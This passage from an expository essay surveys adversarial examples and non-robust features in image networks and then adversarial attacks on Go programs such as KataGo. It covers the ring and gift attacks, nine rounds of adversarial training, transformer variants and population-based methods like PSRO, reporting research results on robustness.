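E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

If a faint texture scores 0.5 by the first measure, and an invisible change can lower the score by 0.8, its worst-case score is −0.3. The texture is useful but not robust, and ordinary training rewards a network for using it.

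To test whether such features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues made a dataset in which every label looked wrong. For example, they could change a picture of a dog imperceptibly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones. With ten classes, guessing would score 10%.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary images |
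|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% |
| Altered towards a class fixed by the original one | 43.7% |

The last row is the strictest test. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from the visible shape will call real dogs cats. A network trained on these labels can do well on ordinary images only by using the faint patterns that the alteration added.

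Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts that these features are predictive but denies that this makes them real properties of the things in the picture. They could be artefacts, which carry information but come partly from the instrument. A lens flare, for instance, helps to locate a light source but is not an object in the scene. Someone who understands lenses can use the flare safely, but someone who takes it for an object will make mistakes.

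Buckner leaves open whether inscrutable features are artefacts. Some may be real even though people can't perceive them, just as some birds see differences in plumage colour that people can't. To tell real features from artefacts, Buckner suggests studying which network designs produce which features, checking whether different methods find the same feature, and checking whether acting on it has the predicted effect. Buckner points out that the second check can mislead us. If we don't know which design choice causes an artefact, we don't know what to vary, and several methods may share the cause.

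*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness only in supervised classification, and counts a feature as useful only if it also helps under other kinds of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that the main cause may be superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. In small models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that training for robustness changed superposition. In a larger image network, they showed only that training for robustness changed superposition.

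The two explanations may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that networks trained against adversarial examples drop more features, which leaves fewer to pack together. In an artificial dataset where the non-robust features were known, the networks dropped exactly those features.

### From images to games

The main lesson for games is that a second learner can benefit from a brittle cue. A strategy can therefore pass Schut and colleagues' teachability test and still be brittle. Agreement between separately trained networks doesn't prove that a strategy is sound either, because they may all have learned the same brittle cue.

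In the image experiments, people decide what a picture shows, so a change they can't see doesn't affect the right answer. But the rules of a game determine which moves win, and moving a single stone can turn a win into a loss. An investigator therefore has to verify that a change to a position is harmless, as Lan and colleagues did for the stones they added to Go positions.

Games also make Buckner's third check easier. If a feature is supposed to show that an attack will succeed, the investigator can play out the attack. A feature that predicts wins only because strong players tend to reach positions with that feature will fail this test, even if it predicted results well in the original games.

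### Five tests and three cases

The table compares three strategies on five tests. The binary-digit strategy is for the pile game in which players take up to three objects. Delfosse and colleagues found the paddle rule in their Pong agents, and the bishop manoeuvre is AlphaZero's.

| Test | Last two binary digits | Follow the opponent's paddle | Bishop to g5, then e3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper search or an exact solution agrees | Yes, by proof | No, the ball's path gives a different answer when the two separate | AlphaZero's own search agrees |
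| The best-responding opponent can't punish it | Yes, by proof | No, similar agents lose if the paddle freezes | No test reported |
| It survives harmless changes | Yes, with piles of any size | No, hiding the paddle reduces play to about random level | No controlled test reported |
| Intervention shows that the policy uses it | Yes | Yes | Shown for concepts that people had labelled |
| Another learner benefits | Yes, anyone who learns the rule | Probably, in ordinary Pong | Yes for a student network, possibly for a grandmaster |
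| **Verdict** | **Sound while the limit is three** | **Brittle** | **Undecided** |

The first two tests check whether the moves are right, and a clear failure of either is enough to reject a strategy. The third shows the range of conditions in which the strategy can be trusted, and the verdict should always state that range.

Intervention instead tests whether the feature affects the policy's moves at all. With 18 objects (10010 in binary), the binary reader takes two. Changing the last digit to 1 makes it take three, while changing the first digit to 0 makes no difference. The paddle rule also passes this test, because an intervention can confirm that a policy uses a feature whether the feature is good or bad. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment shows why the last test is the weakest evidence of soundness.

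AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre may well be sound, but much of the evidence for it comes from AlphaZero itself. Its search relies on the same network that suggested the move, so the search can repeat the network's mistakes. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also checked the values of the puzzle positions by self-play, which has the same limitation. The paper reports that amplifying the directions for human-labelled concepts changed AlphaZero's moves, so the method can find directions that affect play.

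Three further experiments could settle the case. The investigator could use an unrelated engine to compare the manoeuvre with the grandmaster's move at increasing search depths. They could train an adversary from the position after the bishop reaches g5, to see whether Black has a better answer than advancing the pawn. They could also remove the concept's direction from the activations and check whether AlphaZero stops choosing the manoeuvre, using the removal of random directions of the same size as a control.

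### Why a readable strategy can still be brittle

The first two columns show that human readability is neither necessary nor sufficient for soundness. The binary digits are sound but look meaningless inside a network, while the Pong rule takes one sentence to explain and is brittle. Even a sensible, familiar principle can lead to a bad move in some positions, as when Leela's preference for safe moves overrides a winning sacrifice that its earlier layers found.

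Familiar names can also make a strategy seem better understood than it is. Schut and colleagues found that the concept behind the bishop manoeuvre was statistically related to two ordinary ones, gaining space and recapturing pieces. But they warn that any description in words will resemble existing ideas, and that their own descriptions may not capture the whole concept. Ilyas and colleagues similarly argue, in work on images, that as long as a network relies on features people can't perceive, an explanation people find meaningful will leave out part of what the network does.

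## Repairing a weakness and testing the repair

The usual way to repair a brittle policy is to train it further on positions where it fails. In the pile game, someone could add a correct entry for 21 to the memorised table. The table would then win the games that exposed the weakness, but its move at 22 would still be a guess. A repaired policy can pass the old test just by learning one more pattern, so the investigator has to search for failures again, as hard as the first time.

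KataGo's developer began adding ring-shaped groups to its training in December 2022. By May 2023, the network, playing without search, beat the original ring-making adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, as *Adversarial policies in Go* reports. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the repaired network, and the adversary won 47% of games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

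Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences with newly trained adversaries and found a successful attack on each. Their work suggests the following procedure:

1. Run the old adversary against the repaired policy. A good result here is necessary but shows little.
2. Freeze the repaired policy and train the old adversary further against it, to find variations on the known weakness.
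3. Train another adversary from a starting point that predates the known exploit, so that it can find a different one.
4. Repeat the games with much more search for the victim.
5. Measure the repaired policy's ordinary strength, in case the repair has weakened it.

An adversary can also exploit the test itself. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries learned to prolong games until they reached the move limit, when the software scored the unfinished board. It did this in 59% of its training games. Counting these games as losses reduced the share to 22%, and penalizing them more heavily than ordinary losses eliminated them.

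### Three standards of robustness

Tseng and colleagues judge a defence by three standards. One is human robustness, which concerns mistakes that a person would avoid. A policy fails this standard if a person of ordinary skill, asked to choose the moves that the policy is about to get wrong, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. Intention matters because some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already lost, which can defeat a ring attack by accident. They would lose this protection as they improved.

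Training-compute robustness is the cost of producing a successful attacker. For a policy π, it is

C_p(π) = min { compute to train π′ : π′ beats π in at least a share 1 − p of games },

where π′ may use no more computing per move than π. Nobody can try every training method, so a successful attack only shows that the true cost is no higher than what the attacker spent. For p = 50%, the cost can't exceed that of training π itself, because a copy of π would win half its games.

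Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a policy's results improve when it searches more. A useful baseline opponent is a copy of the policy with a fixed number of visits. If the adversary's win rate falls more slowly than the copy's as the victim's visits increase, extra search protects the victim less against the attack than against ordinary strong play.

### Training on selected positions

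At first, KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from handwritten positions based on the ring attack. That share rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more kinds of ring. By December 2023, the network had received about 3.3 times as much of this training as the May version.

Tseng and colleagues trained two adversaries against the December network. They trained one by continuing from an earlier ring adversary, and it won 65% of games when the network used 4,096 visits per move and 27% when the network used 65,536. This adversary nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, which suggests the repair had left fewer ways to attack.

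The other adversary started from a checkpoint that had not yet learned the ring, and it found a new "gift attack", in which KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The network's input marks moves that this rule prohibits, and the gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo with 512 visits, which already makes KataGo stronger than any human.

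In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training. Against the May 2024 network, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. Testing only these two adversaries would have missed a remaining weakness. A third adversary, which built larger, elongated rings, won 75% of games against the network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

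This adversary also beat the older December network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained against that network, so the 27% figure was an underestimate of the weakness. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had carried out the original attack by hand, needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce the December ring attack against 512 visits. He succeeded with the larger ring on his third attempt, against 4,096 visits.

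### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's repairs came after people had found the attacks. To find and repair weaknesses continuously, Tseng and colleagues started with the original, undefended KataGo network and alternated between training this "victim" and training an adversary to beat it. In each round, the victim first played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then froze the victim and trained the adversary against it.

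By the end of each round of defence, the victim beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games with 256 visits. It seldom reached 100%, even though the adversary played a crude strategy. The final victim was also somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games.

The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly against their victims when the victims used 16 or more visits, but the ninth adversary beat every earlier victim, including those three, even at high visit counts. The weaker adversaries had probably got stuck during training, so their failure was little evidence that the victims were robust.

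Tseng and colleagues kept the ninth adversary for testing the final victim and did not train any victim against it. The adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It also won 36% at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against, so the two defences had left a similar weakness.

One objection is that the ninth adversary had an advantage an outside attacker would lack, because it had trained against the victims from every round of the defence. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another adversary from the early checkpoint, without access to the intermediate victims. It won 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

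All the adversaries in the nine rounds used rings, which varied in size, position and the group inside. A person who knew how to beat one adversary would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but the victims learned each variation without learning the general rule.

### A transformer in place of a convolutional network

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighbouring points on the board. David Wu suggested that this local processing might cause the ring weakness. A transformer layer can combine information from anywhere on the board. Tseng and colleagues replaced the main part of the network with a 16-layer transformer and trained it from scratch by self-play.

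The program's estimated strength matches that of the best human players at 32,768 visits and slightly exceeds it at 65,536. The program also won two of three games against professionals. The original ring adversary, without further training, won 2.5% of its games when the program used 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% when the program used 65,536 visits.

Two positions on an 11 × 11 board show the error more directly. In the first, White has a ring and Black is winning, but the transformer program gave White an average win rate of 79.9% with 512 visits. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the program also evaluated the complete ring correctly, so more search could repair the network's error on this small board.

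### What the attacks cost

The table compares the main attacks. The costs include the training of any earlier adversary from which an attacker started.

| Defence | Attack | Victim's visits | Attack's win rate | Cost relative to victim's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Selected positions, May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
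| Nine rounds | Adversary from the early checkpoint | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring adversary | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The attack on the May 2024 network took more compute than the original attack but a smaller percentage of its victim's training compute. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the original ring adversary took 2,223 V100 days, or 10% of its victim's training, and the large-ring adversary took 3,671 days, or 9%. The attack's compute had grown by 65%, but KataGo's own training had grown even more. An attacker who already had the earlier ring adversary needed only another 293 days, less than 1% of the victim's total.

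The transformer's 467% is also misleading because the program had only 563 V100 days of training, far less than the original ring adversary. Retraining that adversary took 409 V100 days, about 73% of the compute used to train the victim. The experiment shows that the transformer has the weakness, but not that a transformer with as much training as KataGo could be attacked with little compute.

A defence can meet one standard and fail another. Against the adversary from the early checkpoint, the nine-round victim improved quickly with more search, but at 512 visits it still made a mistake that a person would avoid. It filled its own last liberty to protect a connection when it could have saved the ring by capturing one of several stones. The attack also took little compute. Against the ninth adversary, the same victim fails the search standard too, since 16 times as many visits lowered the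 adversary's win rate only from 59% to 42%.

Search helps more against attacks whose damage becomes visible sooner. In the gift attack, the loss follows the mistake within a few moves, so a moderately deep search can find it. With a ring, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture. A comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the project, suggests that the new attacks delay the collapse until it is too many steps ahead for the network to detect. This explanation fits the ring attacks better than the gift attack.

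In the games at 512 visits, the adversaries often used slightly more visits than their victims, so they might have won by searching more. Tseng and colleagues retested three adversaries, including the gift adversary, with fewer visits. These three still won 55% to 91% of games with 64 visits, and 13% to 29% with no search.

These win rates give only lower bounds on exploitability. On a scale from −1 to 1, a 56% win rate means exploitability is at least 0.12, while a 42% win rate gives no positive bound. The final nine-round victim still makes blunders that an amateur could prevent, which is a good reason to keep human robustness as a separate standard.

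### Why the weakness persists

The transformer result shows that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. Convolutions could still make it worse, since a small convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues trained as a control became vulnerable at a lower level of play than the transformer did. Local reasoning could also still be a cause, because a transformer can compare distant points but may learn a method that works from neighbour to neighbour.

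*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that a wider view of the board helps. The paper compares two ten-block networks trained on the same million human games, one entirely convolutional and one with three transformer blocks. On 24 games from the original ring adversary, the attack's probability of success was 70.44% against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the one with transformer blocks. This is a large improvement, but it was measured against a known attack, and new adversaries have repeatedly overturned results of this kind.

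Tseng and colleagues' transformer program was still highly vulnerable on small 13 × 13 boards, where information has less far to travel. This suggests that too little depth isn't the main problem, although a much deeper transformer might also do better.

Another explanation is that programs have little experience with rings, because self-play seldom produces them. This is supported by one of the transformer program's games against professionals, which it lost largely because it misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which its developer corrected by adding positions from that opening to the training. Tseng and colleagues had not included those positions.

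Self-play can't be the only source of narrow experience, because Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games and was still vulnerable. Such rings are presumably rare in human games too, so the lack of examples may matter more than where the games come from.

The repairs are harder to explain this way, because they gave the networks many examples of rings and the networks still failed on new ones. Training may fit the examples without finding the rule that unites them, which would be a more general limitation of deep learning. Or the examples may have been too similar, since each of the nine rounds trained the victim mainly against one adversary with a preferred shape.

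An experiment could separate these explanations by training a network on rings of many sizes, positions and inner shapes, then testing it on shapes held back from training. If the network handled the new shapes, narrow experience would be the better explanation. If it failed despite wide coverage, the problem would lie in how it generalises. Repeating the experiment with both network designs would show how much convolutions contribute.

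The answer affects how likely training is to repair the weakness. The online discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* contrasts two cases. In the first, the network nearly has the right concept, and training could remove its one or two errors. In the second, the network has so many errors that a new adversary can always find another. Tseng and colleagues' results are closer to the second case, though most of the errors they found involve a single kind of shape.

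### KataGo in 2026

KataGo now offers its own transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, describes the strongest of them as significantly better at essentially the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This is a clear advance in ordinary strength over Tseng and colleagues' transformer, which was weaker than a convolutional network given the same compute. But Tseng and colleagues' results give no reason to assume that either greater strength or a transformer architecture removes the ring weakness. A test would have to start by playing the known ring adversaries against the new networks, and then train new adversaries against them.

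Neither of two public events from the same summer was such a test, though both could be mistaken for one. Shin Jinseo won his match against KataGo with a two-stone head start and, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a time advantage meant to give both sides roughly equal chances. The match measured how far ahead KataGo is in ordinary play. In August, the eight-time world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by playing messy, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his claim but gives no program version, search settings or record of games. His description fits the attack Pelrine had already carried out, so it isn't evidence about KataGo's latest networks.

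### Training against many opponents

Defending against a known attack takes much less compute than finding the next one. In the nine-round experiment, all the defensive training took 282 V100 days, while training the adversaries took 5,114. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to produce varied attacks, or using training methods that might find and remove weaknesses automatically.

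One such method is policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which keeps a population of policies. It repeatedly works out the best mixture of the policies it has, trains a new policy to beat that mixture, and adds the result to the population. Rock-paper-scissors shows why keeping the old policies matters:

| Population | Best mixture | New policy that beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper |
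| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One-third each | None |

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that trained only to beat its latest opponent would cycle endlessly through rock, paper and scissors. PSRO stops at the equal mixture of the three, which has zero exploitability, but this depends on it finding the best reply at each step. In Go, a training run that failed to find the ring would not add an opponent to the population that could expose the weakness.

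AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a related method called a league. The league included main agents, which tried to play well against everyone, and "exploiters", which tried to find weaknesses in the main agents. This resembles nine-round training but with more varied opponents, and it has the same bottleneck because an exploiter that stopped training too soon might never discover the ring.

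There is some direct evidence that training against a population of opponents helps. Tseng and colleagues cite work by Czempin and Gleave, who found in two simple environments that new adversaries took longer to exploit a victim trained this way. By the standards above, this is an improvement in training-compute robustness. The result doesn't show that no exploit remained, or that the benefit would carry over to Go.

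DeepNash, another DeepMind program, is trained directly towards an equilibrium, where its exploitability would be zero. It still learns by self-play, but its training penalises departures from a reference policy, which damps the cycling seen in rock-paper-scissors. When the policy settles, it becomes the new reference and the process repeats.

The method scaled to Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces whose game tree, Tseng and colleagues note, is 10^175 times larger than Go's. DeepNash's main results in the full game are wins against people and other programs, which show strong play but don't measure exploitability. The convergence guarantee applies to an idealised version of the algorithm, much like the self-play guarantee that failed to protect KataGo. To measure DeepNash's exploitability, an investigator would have to freeze it and train an adversary against it, as with any other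 repair.
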